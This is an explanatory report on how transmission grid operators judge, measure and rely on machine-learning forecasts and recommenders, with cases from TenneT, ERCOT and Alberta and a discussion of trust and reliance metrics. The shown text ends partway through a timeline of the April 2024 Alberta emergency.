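# How grid operators trust, question and use machine-learning decision support

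## What do grid operators decide, and where does machine learning advise them?

A high-voltage electricity grid carries power from generators to the regional networks that supply homes and factories. The company that runs such a grid is called a transmission system operator (TSO), such as TenneT in the Netherlands, RTE in France or Elia in Belgium. Every TSO keeps at least one control room staffed day and night. The operators, or dispatchers, on shift there watch flows and voltages. When one is at risk of breaching its limit, they decide what to change on the grid and give the order.

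Much of the work in a control room is already automated. *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (Marot, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) lists balancing generation, reconnecting lines after a fault and running routine security checks among the automated tasks. Operators still manually carry out planned switching, study the grid around outages and handle emergencies. Machine learning is now being introduced into this manual work. Machine-learning programs derive their rules from past or simulated data, whereas older software follows equations written by engineers. In the control room, they mostly serve as decision support, which means they inform or advise the operator but do not act on the grid themselves.

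Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) judged in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that the deployment of such tools in TSO control rooms was "still in its infancy". The paper comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. Whether operators believe the tools, and whether they should, matters because an unrelieved overload can set off a chain of failures that ends in a blackout.

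### From a warning to an order

Every line and transformer has a limit on the power it can carry, mostly because current heats the conductor. Operators must keep the grid within these limits both now and after the loss of any single element, a rule called N-1 security. For example, if two identical parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts (MW) and each is carrying 60 MW, both are within their limits while everything is in service, a condition engineers call N-0. If one line fails (N-1), the other has to carry all 120 MW, which is 20 percent over its limit.

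Contingency analysis finds such cases. The software removes one element from a model of the grid, recomputes the flows, notes any violated limit, puts the element back and goes on to the next. The resulting list shows congestion, meaning any line or transformer that is beyond its limit now or would be after one failure.

On an ordinary day, operators first see a problem in a forecast. For example, contingency analysis of the expected flows may show that a line would reach 115 percent of its limit at two in the afternoon if its neighbour failed. Operators then mostly explore remedies themselves, relying on experience to find the relevant ones, and check their choice in a simulation tool, according to *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* by Marot, Rozier and colleagues at RTE (2020).

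*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, follows one real congestion event from beginning to end. Koster spent two half-shifts in a TenneT control room for the 110 and 150 kilovolt grid, observed eight operators and talked with four of them. This single case, reconstructed from notes and sketches, followed the ordinary pattern except that the forecast had missed the problem.

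A senior operator saw the loading on one branch of the grid climb to 110 percent but did not intervene yet. This fits a habit Koster describes among operators, who knowingly accept N-1 loadings of 100 to 120 percent for a while, more readily on overhead lines, which the air cools, than on buried cables. He checked the surrounding network for possible relief and opened the forecast, which showed no congestion there. When the loading reached 120 percent, the alarms went off and he started on remedies.

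His first idea was to reroute the power. Electricity divides among the available paths according to their impedance, the opposition each path offers to the current. An operator therefore cannot send power down a chosen line, but can change which paths exist. Operators often do this inside substations, where lines connect to busbars, heavy conductors that act as shared junctions. Opening a coupler, the switch that joins two busbars, splits the substation into two separate junctions and shifts the flows on the surrounding lines. Busbar splitting costs little beyond wear on the switches, but the new arrangement must itself be N-1 secure. The operator worked out two reroutings and ran a contingency study on each, but neither relieved the overload enough.

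He then considered redispatch, which means changing the output of power plants so that less power flows through the bottleneck. The TSO has to compensate the producers, and the arrangements would have taken too long. A forced shutdown looked risky. So he went back to the map and found a section of the grid that he could isolate. The study confirmed that this would end the overload but leave the section without N-1 security. He accepted that, specified the switching sequence and passed it to a colleague to carry out.

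Once the emergency was contained, he arranged redispatch after all. One producer's reduction did not cover the 50 MW surplus, so he filed a second request. Meanwhile, he compared forecasts with live measurements across several systems to find the cause. A plant that had declared zero output was producing 70 MW.

Operators use both software and the telephone to send orders from the control room. The redispatch requests in this case went through a software portal, but Koster found the telephone still essential for dealing with producers, regional colleagues and maintenance crews. Even moving one coupler requires contact with staff on site, because the switching can endanger people working nearby. Svensson (2025) reports in *Being in Control* that for balancing, the separate job of keeping supply equal to demand, the Nordic TSOs also activated their manual reserves mainly by telephone and were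 automating the process.

The first remedy for an overload varies by grid. Koster describes switching as the most common remedy and notes that TenneT's 110 kilovolt grid offers few chances for redispatch. For transmission grids more broadly, *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* (Holzhueter, Lytaev and colleagues, 2025) calls redispatch the traditional but costly remedy. Switching is cheaper, but *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues), a paper on a recommender for TenneT's operators, describes it as largely unexploited because there are so many possible actions.

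In a substation with two busbars and six lines, each line can connect to either busbar, which gives 32 distinct groupings if mirror images are counted once. Three such substations together allow 32,768 combinations, which nobody tries by hand. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a project by NESO, the body that runs Great Britain's electricity system, concluded that manual methods become more complex once two or three switching actions are involved. Recommenders, which are tools that propose specific actions, are meant to help operators search these options.

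### How experienced operators choose

The operator in Koster's case had an idea, tested it, dropped it and went on to another, rather than listing all the options and scoring them. Psychologists call this recognition-primed decision making, after a model by Gary Klein. Experts recognize a situation as a familiar kind, which brings a plausible action to mind. They imagine how that action would play out, carry it out if it seems to work, and look for another only if it doesn't.

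*Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations* (Greitzer and Podmore, 2008), a report for the US Department of Energy, adapts the model to control rooms. An operator picks up cues, such as an alarm or a shrinking reserve, and matches them to a pattern, such as a grid where one more failure would start a cascade. The operator then builds a story of what is happening and recalls an action script, such as switching a line or moving generation. Before acting, the operator tests the script against mental models, which are rules of thumb about how the grid behaves ("adding capacitance raises the local voltage"). Experienced operators can usually tell the direction of an effect this way, but its size is much harder to estimate when the grid is in an unusual state, and there may be no time to run a simulation.

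The worked example is a conversation among operators who are restoring a grid after a blackout. They want to join two separated areas, West and Central, at a breaker, but the voltage is too high on the western side and too low on the central side. They agree to use a power station in a third area to raise the voltage in Central. They increase its output three times, but nothing changes at the breaker. Eventually they work out that another breaker, which their screens show as closed, is open, so the power station isn't connected to Central. Then they recall that a line without load acts as a capacitor and raises the voltage at the end that feeds it. They disconnect the line from West and energise it from Central, which brings the two voltages together.

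Greitzer and Podmore note that both times the operators chose the first feasible plan without weighing pros and cons. Nobody mentioned adjusting the transformers, which might also have helped.

Operators never held this conversation, so it is weak evidence for the model. Greitzer and Podmore refer in their summary to transcripts from a simulated scenario, but in the appendix they call the script hypothetical and say they constructed it. Since they already held the model, their script was almost certain to fit it. The example is useful only for showing what the model means in a control room. Their remarks from simulator training are somewhat better evidence, though they are impressions without counts. They report that novices tend to close the breaker and see what happens, while experienced operators want to be sure they can anticipate the result.

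Other descriptions are consistent with this model. The 2022 paper by Marot and colleagues uses engineer Jens Rasmussen's decision ladder, a diagram of the steps from first alert through diagnosis and predicted consequences to execution. Novices go through every step, while experts skip some. Koster's event partly fits the model because the operator tried one option after another, but he also explicitly weighed a trade-off when he gave up N-1 security. The model is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it from grid control rooms.

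If this account is broadly right, software recommendations are at a disadvantage because they arrive without the cues that make an action recalled from experience seem sensible to an operator. Greitzer and Podmore warned that analytical tools often produce counter-intuitive recommendations, and that this can be a problem even when the recommendations are correct.

### Four kinds of advice

Machine learning can advise a grid operator at several points between the first warning and the order, and the operator has to accept something different at each one.

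| Output | Example | What the operator has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The wind power or line loading expected at 14:00 | The figure is close enough to plan on |
| Security prediction | "Insecure" for the loss of a certain line | A full simulation would give the same answer |
| Alarm | A signal that trouble is likely within the hour | This deserves attention now, and silence means that nothing does |
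| Proposed action | A ranked list of switching actions | The action will work, it leaves the grid secure, and no clearly better one is missing |

A forecast is the hardest of these to check on shift, because the only real test is to wait for the outcome. Koster saw operators repeatedly compare forecasts with live measurements as they came in, or with the weather and market prices.

A security prediction comes from a model trained on many simulated disturbances, so it can be made without running a new simulation. The operator can check the prediction by running the simulation, but that takes up the time the model was meant to save.

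Part of the trouble with alarms is their number. Marot and colleagues describe operators swamped by superfluous information, so any further alarm has to be worth the attention it takes. Leyli-abadi and colleagues mention a design in which an AI assistant alerts the operator ahead of time when confidence in its own actions is low. The operator then has to assess the assistant as well as the grid. The absence of an alarm can also mislead operators. Koster's list of known errors with automation includes failing to act because no alert came.

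A proposed action is easier to test. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that gives the operator a ranked list of candidate actions. The operator tries them in a load-flow simulation, which computes how power would flow through the grid, and confirms one for execution. The operator can check this way whether a candidate relieves the overload, but the list may still omit a better one.

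It also doesn't protect against a bad forecast, because these outputs build on one another. TenneT's recommender takes its data from the forecasting software. During the event Koster observed, the forecast showed no congestion, so a recommender working from it would have had nothing to solve. An operator who tested a proposal against the same forecast would have repeated the error.

### Trust and reliance

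Trust is the operator's belief that a tool will help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the actual use of the tool's output. They often occur together, but one can occur without the other.

Suppose a recommender proposes splitting a busbar to relieve an overload. One operator trusts the tool but doesn't follow the proposal, because she solved the same overload another way last week and orders that again. A colleague doubts the tool but follows the proposal because he has ten minutes to deal with two overloads and no better option. A questionnaire measuring trust would rank the two operators in the opposite order to a log of their actions, which measures reliance.

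More trust or more reliance is not good in itself. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring advice that would have improved the decision. Over-reliance means following wrong advice or failing to check advice. By this definition, an operator who accepts a correct proposal without checking it also over-relies, because they would have accepted a wrong one just as easily.

How often operators follow a tool is therefore a poor measure of how well they use it. Of 100 proposals, 90 might be better than what the operator would have done alone and 10 worse. One operator could follow the 90 better proposals and reject the 10 worse ones. Another could also follow 90 but accept all 10 worse proposals and reject 10 better ones, over-relying on the tool ten times and under-relying on it ten times.

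Operators on shift have no such tally, and N-1 security makes it hard to build one from experience. Most of the failures the rule guards against do not happen on a given day, so the line will usually hold whether an operator dismisses a correct warning or acts on a false one.

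## How can trust, reliance and workload be measured in a control room?

In a simulator, researchers can often determine which advice was right because they choose the scenarios and compute the outcomes, but nobody can tell operators this during a real shift. A log of switching actions does not record attitudes or mental effort, so researchers also use questionnaires, heart monitors and screen recordings.

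Two grid studies together used most of these instruments. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of ACAT, an early recommender for contingency analysis. One domain expert solved seven scenarios with and without its advice, over three part-days in a replica control room at a US national laboratory. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates GridOptions, TenneT's recommender, with eight senior operators in their own control room.

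### Questionnaires

The Madsen and Gregor trust questionnaire, published in 2000, divides trust into five constructs. Three are users' judgments of a system's reliability (it performs consistently), technical competence (it performs accurately) and understandability (they can see how it works and predict what it will do). The other two are closer to feelings. Faith is the belief that the system will do well even in untested situations, and personal attachment is a strong preference for working with it. Users rate their agreement with statements such as "The system analyzes problems consistently".

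Wenskovitch and colleagues put ACAT's name into the statements and wrote a second version about the operating procedures that the expert used when ACAT was off. The second version was a sensible addition because a trust score of 2.3 out of 5 means little on its own but can be compared with a score for the procedures.

The questionnaire measures perceived reliability, which can differ greatly from actual reliability, especially after only a few trials. An average can also hide differing opinions. The ACAT expert's ratings averaged 1.86 for the statement that he understood how the tool would assist his decisions, but between 2.43 and 2.57 for the other three understandability items. Wenskovitch and colleagues suggest that he distinguished between understanding the tool and seeing how it was useful. Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a short guide to the scale, says that nobody had yet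 reported a full validation.

Versions of the questionnaire also differ. Viebahn and colleagues adapted it to ask about familiarity with AI decision support tools, general confidence in them and willingness to use them daily. Their trust score largely measures an attitude to such tools in general, so it makes no sense to compare it with the score for ACAT.

Both teams measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. In the standard form they also weight these six dimensions by importance, though researchers often omit this step. The ACAT study used a six-point rating scale and the GridOptions study used a ten-point scale.

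Self-rated performance is the weakest of the six. The ACAT expert gave himself the top mark in all seven scenarios, although in three of them he left a limit violated in at least one run. Easy test conditions can also push scores to the bottom of the scale. The three operators' ratings of GridOptions gave an overall workload of 0 out of 100, so no later version can improve on it. That score also doesn't show how demanding the tool would be during an emergency.

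The System Usability Scale (SUS) consists of ten statements about ease of use, five positive and five negative, which users rate from 1 to 5. To score it, researchers subtract 1 from each positive rating, subtract each negative rating from 5, add up the results and multiply by 2.5, which gives a score from 0 to 100. None of the statements concerns the quality of the advice, so a recommender that is easy to use but gives bad advice could score well.

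### Heartbeats, clocks and penalties

Heart-rate variability offers a measure of workload that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A chest harness records the heart's electrical signal, which has a sharp peak at each beat. The intervals between peaks always vary a little, and they vary less when mental workload rises. (Heart rate itself is a poor guide, since some studies found that it rises with workload and others that it falls.)

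Researchers summarise variation in the intervals between heartbeats in several ways. SDNN is the standard deviation of the intervals, in milliseconds, and RMSSD is the root mean square of the differences between successive intervals. The LF/HF ratio compares slow fluctuations (0.04 to 0.15 cycles per second) with faster ones (0.15 to 0.4). A low SDNN together with a high LF/HF ratio suggests a high workload.

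These metrics conflicted in one of the six ACAT scenarios that yielded enough heart data to analyse. In another, only the metrics computed directly from the intervals between heartbeats indicated extra workload with the tool. Speech and movement also affect the heartbeat, which is a problem in a job that involves so much talking on the phone.

Completion times can mislead when an expert repeats a scenario, because he may remember the solution. Wenskovitch and colleagues timed an expert from when the problem appeared until he had put his plan into effect. In one easy scenario, his second run took a third as long as his first, and his third took no measurable time because he remembered the solution. ACAT was available only on the third run, so the time saved could be wrongly credited to the tool. Speed is also ambiguous because an operator who accepts a proposal unchecked will be faster than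 one who tests it.

Penalty scores measure the quality of the operator's solution. The action penalty grows with every device the operator switches and every megawatt of generation moved, since redispatch costs money and switching carries some risk of equipment failure. The system penalty adds up how far each element remains outside its limits. Both scores are needed because an operator who does nothing incurs no action penalty.

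Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust*, designed the system penalty with Weber's law in mind, under which the smallest change people notice grows in proportion to the starting level. They tested the scores with operations engineering staff, who lowered the total system penalty in 85 percent of scenarios. Even so, a penalty leaves out much of what an operator has to consider. In the congestion event that Koster followed at TenneT, the operator at first decided against redispatch because he couldn't arrange it in time, and a megawatt count wouldn't reflect that.

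Different measures can disagree widely, as they did in one medium-difficulty ACAT scenario in which the grid had lost a transformer. With the tool, the expert took almost twice as long and rated mental demand, time pressure and effort higher, but his heart data indicated a slightly lower workload and his action penalty was about half as large. A researcher who measured only time would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about ACAT from one who measured only penalties. The expert had already solved the scenario once without the tool, so memory may account for some of the improvement.

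### Tracing who perceives, decides and acts

These scores don't show designers where in the work something went wrong. The Joint Control Framework, developed by Lundberg and Johansson, is a method for diagramming the work. Analysts watch a recording and place each step on a timeline as a perception, a decision or an action. They also note whether a person or a machine performs it, and how abstract it is. The levels of abstraction run from physical equipment, through plans and trade-offs, up to "frames", which are the operator's view of what kind of situation this is.

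Viebahn and colleagues recorded three operators using GridOptions and derived a 20-step pattern of use from the recordings. An operator decides to analyse the next day's congestion, opens the tool and chooses the data. The operator looks at the forecast for the grid as planned, identifies the congested hours and checks which elements are overloaded. The next steps are to add the tool's proposed strategies to the table, pick the best one and inspect its loadings in the same way. The operator then opens a drawing of the substation to see the exact switching.

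They computed two new scores from such traces. Design accuracy measures how closely the recorded steps match those the designers expected, and consistency measures how much operators differ from one another. Both scores were at or near 100.

A perfect match shows only that people used the screens as intended, because an operator who picks a bad strategy can go through the same 20 steps. Omitted steps are also hard to interpret. Operators sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew the switching actions, but on a recording this looks the same as not bothering to check.

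### Counting good and bad reliance

To find out whether operators rely on a tool when they should, researchers need to know four things about each case: the operator's initial judgement, the tool's advice, the operator's final decision and the right answer. Researchers usually ask people to commit to a judgement before they see the advice, then let them revise it.

Two ratios summarise the results. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of initially wrong judgements that people correct after right advice. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of initially right judgements that they keep against wrong advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) takes the definitions from a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues:

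- relative AI reliance = wrong judgements corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong judgements that met right advice
- relative self-reliance = right judgements kept against wrong advice ÷ all right judgements that met wrong advice

Suppose operators have to judge whether the grid would survive a certain failure, and a tool advises "secure" or "insecure". In 10 cases, Operator A's first judgment is wrong and the tool is right, and she switches to the tool's answer in 4 of them. In 5 other cases, her first judgment is right and the tool is wrong, and she keeps her own answer in 4. Operator B faces the same 15 disagreements but handles them worse.

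| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 10) | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong advice resisted (of 5) | 4 | 2 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Final decisions that match the advice (of 15) | 5 | 5 |
| Correct final decisions (of 15) | 8 | 4 |

Both operators end up agreeing with the tool in 5 of 15 cases, yet A makes twice as many correct decisions. If they also face 35 cases in which they agree with the tool from the start and don't change their minds, both reach an agreement rate of 80 percent. The *switch fraction*, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which people change to the advice, is also the same for both. The ratios also show that A under-relies on the tool, since she resists bad advice well but ignores most of the good advice.

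The same problem appears with real participants, though in a study from outside the grid. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, had 57 people with some AI background review 20 alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The software was right on 14 and wrong on 6. One group saw only its verdict, another also had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a chatbot about them.

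Agreement with the software rose from 0.74 without explanations to 0.86 with the dashboard and 0.89 with the chatbot. Relative self-reliance fell from 0.57 to 0.29 and 0.11 respectively, so people with the chatbot gave up nearly all their correct judgements when the software contradicted them. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because it was higher in both groups with explanations (0.74 and 0.71, against 0.62 without). Nor would a trust questionnaire, on which the dashboard scored 4.20 and the chatbot 4.23. The exact ratios are uncertain because each person saw at most six wrong verdicts, but the fall is large.

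Other experiments also found that the two ratios can change independently. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but people did not override wrong advice more often (37.7 percent of the time with explanations, 40.0 percent without).

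Asking people how much they rely on a tool is a poor substitute for watching them use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between self-reported reliance and following the advice was 0.425, which accounts for about 18 percent of the variation between participants.

Some scoring rules make over-reliance impossible to detect. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a simulated process-industry control room in which researchers scored 23 participants partly on how closely they followed the AI's suggestions. This is defensible when the suggestions are optimal, as the experimenters had ensured. If the tool were faulty, participants would score higher for copying its mistakes.

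The two ratios are the best available measure of reliance, but they suit some kinds of advice better than others. A full simulation can check whether a security prediction is right. A proposed switching action usually has no single right answer because several remedies may work, and Wenskovitch and colleagues call the lack of an agreed correct answer a major challenge. To apply the ratios to switching advice, researchers would first have to decide what counts as right, for example any action that removes the overload and keeps the grid N-1 secure.

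The ratios also exclude every case where the operator and the tool initially agree, including those where both are wrong because they used the same bad forecast.

The two-step procedure can also distort behaviour, because operators don't normally write down a judgement before they look at a screen. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists only a few techniques that improve reliance, including those that force people to think before they accept advice. Asking for a first judgement may have a similar effect, so operators could be more careful in a study than on shift.

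### Who takes part, and how many

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. The experiments averaged about 309 participants, but 20 of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers. Grid studies tend to have suitable participants, but very few of them.

Certified operators, who have passed the exams required to work a shift, have knowledge and habits that engineers and students lack. They know their own grid well enough to recognise a situation and recall a remedy. They also know which producers will answer the phone and how long a crew needs to reach a substation. Some of their habits, such as tolerating a moderate N-1 overload for a while, might look like errors to a student. Engineers understand the physics and can judge whether a proposal is technically sound, but they may never have had to choose between two remedies with an alarm sounding.

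An artificial test grid removes part of this advantage, because even a certified operator is in some respects a novice on an unfamiliar grid. The ACAT scenarios used the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard research model that the expert had never worked with before the experiment.

Control-room operators are hard to recruit for studies because there are few of them, and a colleague has to cover the desk of anyone who spends an afternoon in a simulator. The GridOptions user group consisted of eight senior operators. For ACAT, pandemic limits on room capacity also led Wenskovitch and colleagues to study one person instead of a team.

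The GridOptions evaluation is unusual because its eight participants were working grid operators. All eight filled in the trust questionnaire and worked through 11 small tasks with the tool. Only three went on to do the recorded sessions and rate workload and usability, and the researchers had picked two of those three for their excellent results on the tasks. None of the tests included poor advice from the tool, so they can't show whether the operators would have noticed it.

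Other industries have the same difficulty. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) reports NASA-TLX workload ratings from real reactor operators in a nuclear control room staffed by a crew of five.

A small sample can expose many problems, but it is weak evidence that a problem doesn't exist. The figures below assume participants are drawn at random from a large population of operators. The middle column gives the chance that at least one participant has a problem that affects one in five operators. The last column gives the largest share of operators who could have a problem that no participant showed, at 95 percent confidence.

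| Participants | Chance of seeing the problem at least once | Share that could still be affected if nobody shows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95% |
| 8 | 83% | 31% |
| 15 | 96% | 18% |

Testing with one person can reveal that a tool labels locations in a way operators don't use, which a developer can fix the next day. Many trials with the same person show only how consistent that person is. Testing with eight people will probably uncover most of the common difficulties. But even if all eight resist a piece of wrong advice, nearly a third of operators elsewhere might still follow it.

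The GridOptions study is a special case because its eight participants were the entire user group. For questions that all eight answered, the results have no sampling error for that group at that time. Applying them to new recruits or to another TSO reintroduces uncertainty.

Fifteen people are still too few for most comparisons between groups. Suppose eight of them see explanations and seven don't. If six of the eight and one of the seven catch an error in the advice, the difference is just statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.04), but if two of the seven catch it, the difference is no longer significant (p = 0.13). Testing every participant under both conditions makes better use of a small group, but then people remember the scenarios, as the ACAT expert did.

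The reliance ratios need especially large amounts of data. Suppose operators are initially wrong in 20 percent of cases and the tool is wrong in 10 percent, independently. Out of 100 cases, only 18 would count towards relative AI reliance and 8 towards relative self-reliance. At ten minutes a case, an operator would spend almost 17 hours to produce 26 useful observations. Researchers can shorten this by planting more errors in the advice, but operators will learn to distrust a tool that is wrong in a third of cases.

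### The AI4REALNET test protocol

In 2020 Marot and colleagues noted that no standard protocol existed for testing AI assistants. They called for shared benchmark tasks on realistic synthetic grids, because real data are often confidential. They cited one study whose researchers had judged their own assistant by criteria they had devised themselves, which were performance, usability and how much users learned. The AI4REALNET project has since written its own protocol, deliverable D4.1. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a project summary in the European Commission's research database, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios in the protocol, for the project's three industries.

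CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* describes an evaluation protocol that covers technical performance and scalability, robustness and safety, and the balance between AI and human. To test robustness, software agents simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures while the AI is running. Other procedures assess workload, trust and user experience through InteractiveAI, the project's shared operator interface. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* provides for two validation campaigns.

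A common protocol would fix the worst current problem, which is that two grid studies can both report "trust" and mean different things. It would not make more operators available, so the indicators that need people would still depend on the same few senior staff, while the technical ones can run on thousands of simulated days. With 62 indicators, some differences will also appear by chance. If researchers tested them all at the usual 5 percent level and nothing had really changed, about three would still look significant. The campaigns would be more convincing if the researchers named in advance the few human measures that matter most, including resistance to wrong advice. AI4REALNET runs until March 2027, according to *AINETUS*, a presentation by the project's coordinator (Bessa, 2026).

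## How do control rooms use machine-learning forecasts?

Control rooms depend on forecasts more routinely than on any other kind of machine-learning advice. Operators need to know hours ahead how much power wind farms and solar panels will produce and how much customers will use. Other power plants have to cover the difference, which engineers call the net load.

A wind forecast normally comes from two models. A weather model computes wind speeds from the physics of the atmosphere, and a second model, often a machine-learning one, converts them into megawatts using each wind farm's past output. The operator sees only the resulting curve and can't tell from it which model was at fault when the forecast is wrong.

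The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves about 90 percent of the state's electricity demand, though unlike TenneT it doesn't own the lines. Its published control-room procedures set out in detail how operators should handle forecasts. Forecast errors matter a great deal there because the grid can rely heavily on solar power, whose share reached a record 73 percent on 2 May 2026, according to an ERCOT (2026) update on large loads.

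### From several forecasts to one plan

ERCOT received wind and solar forecasts from three suppliers in 2022, according to *Wind and Solar Power Forecast Management* (2022), a webinar announcement from the industry group ESIG. *Usage of Probabilistic Wind and Solar Forecasts at ERCOT* (Mago, 2023) describes hourly forecasts for the next seven days and five-minute forecasts for the next two hours. ERCOT pays most suppliers partly based on the accuracy of their forecasts.

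At ERCOT, only one forecast is active at a time. Mago's *Wind and Solar Forecasting Practices at ERCOT* reports that operators gained the power to select the active wind forecast in 2018, a year after ERCOT added a Reliability Risk Desk to its control room. For demand, ERCOT chooses among several of its own models, each tied to a different weather forecast, according to Khan's *Probabilistic Near Term Uncertainty Risk Assessments*.

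The active forecasts go into the study that checks whether enough plants will be running to meet demand plus reserves. Every five minutes, the dispatch software also uses the short-range forecasts to adjust the output of other plants before an expected rise or fall in wind and solar output.

ERCOT sizes some of its reserves from past forecast errors. For capacity that can start within 30 minutes, it uses the errors in net-load forecasts made six hours ahead. If 95 out of 100 past errors were below 2,500 MW, for example, 2,500 MW of reserves would cover the 95th percentile. Mago notes that ERCOT covers a higher percentile in hours when net load could rise steeply.

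Control rooms also use the wind and solar forecasts in the next-day study and in outage planning. If a forecast overstates wind output in one region by 1,000 MW, the grid model has 1,000 MW of generation in the wrong place. Contingency analysis may then report congestion that never arises, or miss congestion that does. One plant's undeclared output had a similar effect in the event Koster followed at TenneT.

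Operators at ERCOT's Reliability Risk Desk check the next six hours for shortages. Following the desk's manual (ERCOT, 2025), they allow for less wind and more demand than forecast. If a shortage appears four to six hours ahead, they contact the companies whose wind farms have large errors in their plans and consider whether another demand model would do better. If the shortage persists into the last three hours and imports can't cover it, they check that their allowances are reasonable, then discuss with the shift supervisor whether to warn the market or start more plants. ERCOT (2026) added solar forecasts to this procedure in January 2026.

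### Forecasting customers who react to prices

Some customers' electricity use is hard to forecast. These include what ERCOT calls "large flexible loads", which are big sites that can cut their consumption quickly. Most are cryptocurrency mines. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) put crypto load at 3,700 MW in February 2025.

Mines cut back when electricity is expensive. From June to September they also try to use less power during each month's peak in demand, because their consumption at those four peaks affects what they pay for the transmission grid. Butler points out that a forecast should therefore predict when market participants expect the peak, even if they are wrong.

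ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists the models behind the forecast. The tool averages the outputs of seven of them, including a decision tree, a random forest and several boosted models. A separate neural network provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather. A person could follow the steps in a small decision tree, but not in an average of seven models, some of which contain many trees.

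In the conference presentation *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML*, ERCOT employees Tirupati and Fu (2025) used this forecast to argue for explainable AI, meaning methods that show how a model reached its result. They proposed showing how much weather, time of day, day of the week, electricity prices and stress on the grid influence the load. If the forecast shows mines cutting 1,500 MW at 6 p.m. and the explanation attributes the cut to an expected price spike, the operator can check whether that spike still looks likely.

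Their requirements for grid software also include reproducible and traceable results, for reasons such as regulation and legal disputes. An explanation that is adequate for a later legal dispute may not help an operator who has ten minutes to make a decision.

Tirupati and Fu expected explanations to improve accuracy, reliability and trust, but they presented no trial with operators. They listed the large-load forecast as already in operation, but wrote only that explainable AI "can provide" the insights. ERCOT therefore seems to have started using the forecast before it had the explanations, even though its white paper lists poor explainability as one reason for the slow adoption of machine learning.

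The forecast will matter more if the customers now applying to connect actually do. In May 2026 ERCOT was tracking requests for about 438 gigawatts of large loads, about five times the record demand of August 2023. Data centres made up around 89 percent of the requested load.

### What operators do when a forecast misses

The simplest response to a poor forecast is to switch to another supplier's. ERCOT's operators consider switching when the active wind forecast has exceeded what the wind farms could produce by more than 2,000 MW for at least three hours, or by 3,000 MW for at least one hour. A reliability concern can also justify a switch. In each case, the other supplier must have been more accurate. Before switching, the operator logs both suppliers' accuracy and informs the shift supervisor.

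The manual warns against continuously switching between suppliers for a small gain, which it calls "chasing the forecast". A supplier that did slightly better in the last hour may have been lucky. The megawatt thresholds apply only to forecasts that were too high. This makes sense because a shortfall in wind power can leave the grid short of electricity, while operators can usually curtail a surplus.

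Operators can also keep the forecast but plan for a larger error. They use a small margin when uncertainty is typical for the hour and month, and a larger one when they expect volatile conditions. The procedure doesn't define "volatile", so operators have to use their judgement. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2003* (2025) provides for updated reserve quantities two days in advance for days that look especially hard to forecast.

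Neither reaction helps much if all the suppliers miss the same thing. Ice on turbine blades can stop a wind farm in a strong wind, so a model that uses only wind data will predict high output. ERCOT became able to override wind forecasts manually in 2015. To show why this is needed, its manual describes a case from that December, when turbines froze and actual output fell far below a series of forecasts.

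A wind forecast can be overridden ahead of a storm only if it is persistently too high, by more than 20 percent of the affected wind farms' capacity or 1,000 MW in a region. Several weather sources must also predict a winter or tropical storm for the same period. The operator then calls an engineer, who analyses the case and may lower the forecast. ERCOT (2021) expected to override solar forecasts only very rarely.

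Software makes some corrections automatically. ERCOT projects how fast wind output will rise or fall over the next few minutes. If output moves in the opposite direction to the projection for more than 25 minutes, the software sets the projected change to zero. For solar, the limit is 35 minutes.

These are written procedures, and operators may not always follow them. The forecast checks that Koster saw at TenneT were less formal.

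### A missed forecast in Alberta

On 5 April 2024 the Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO), which runs the Canadian province's grid, had to disconnect customers for the first time since 2013. Its studies the evening before had shown 800 MW of spare supply, but wind output was 900 MW below forecast, according to an AESO representative in Discover Airdrie's *Recent grid alerts explained*.

Alberta's market watchdog, the Market Surveillance Administrator (MSA), later reconstructed the morning's events in *Alberta electricity system events on January 13 and April 5, 2024* (2024).

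| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:00 | Wind farms are producing about 1,300 MW |
| About 02:30 | A generating unit, Genesee Repower 1, trips |
| 06:49 | AESO declares a level 3 energy emergency |
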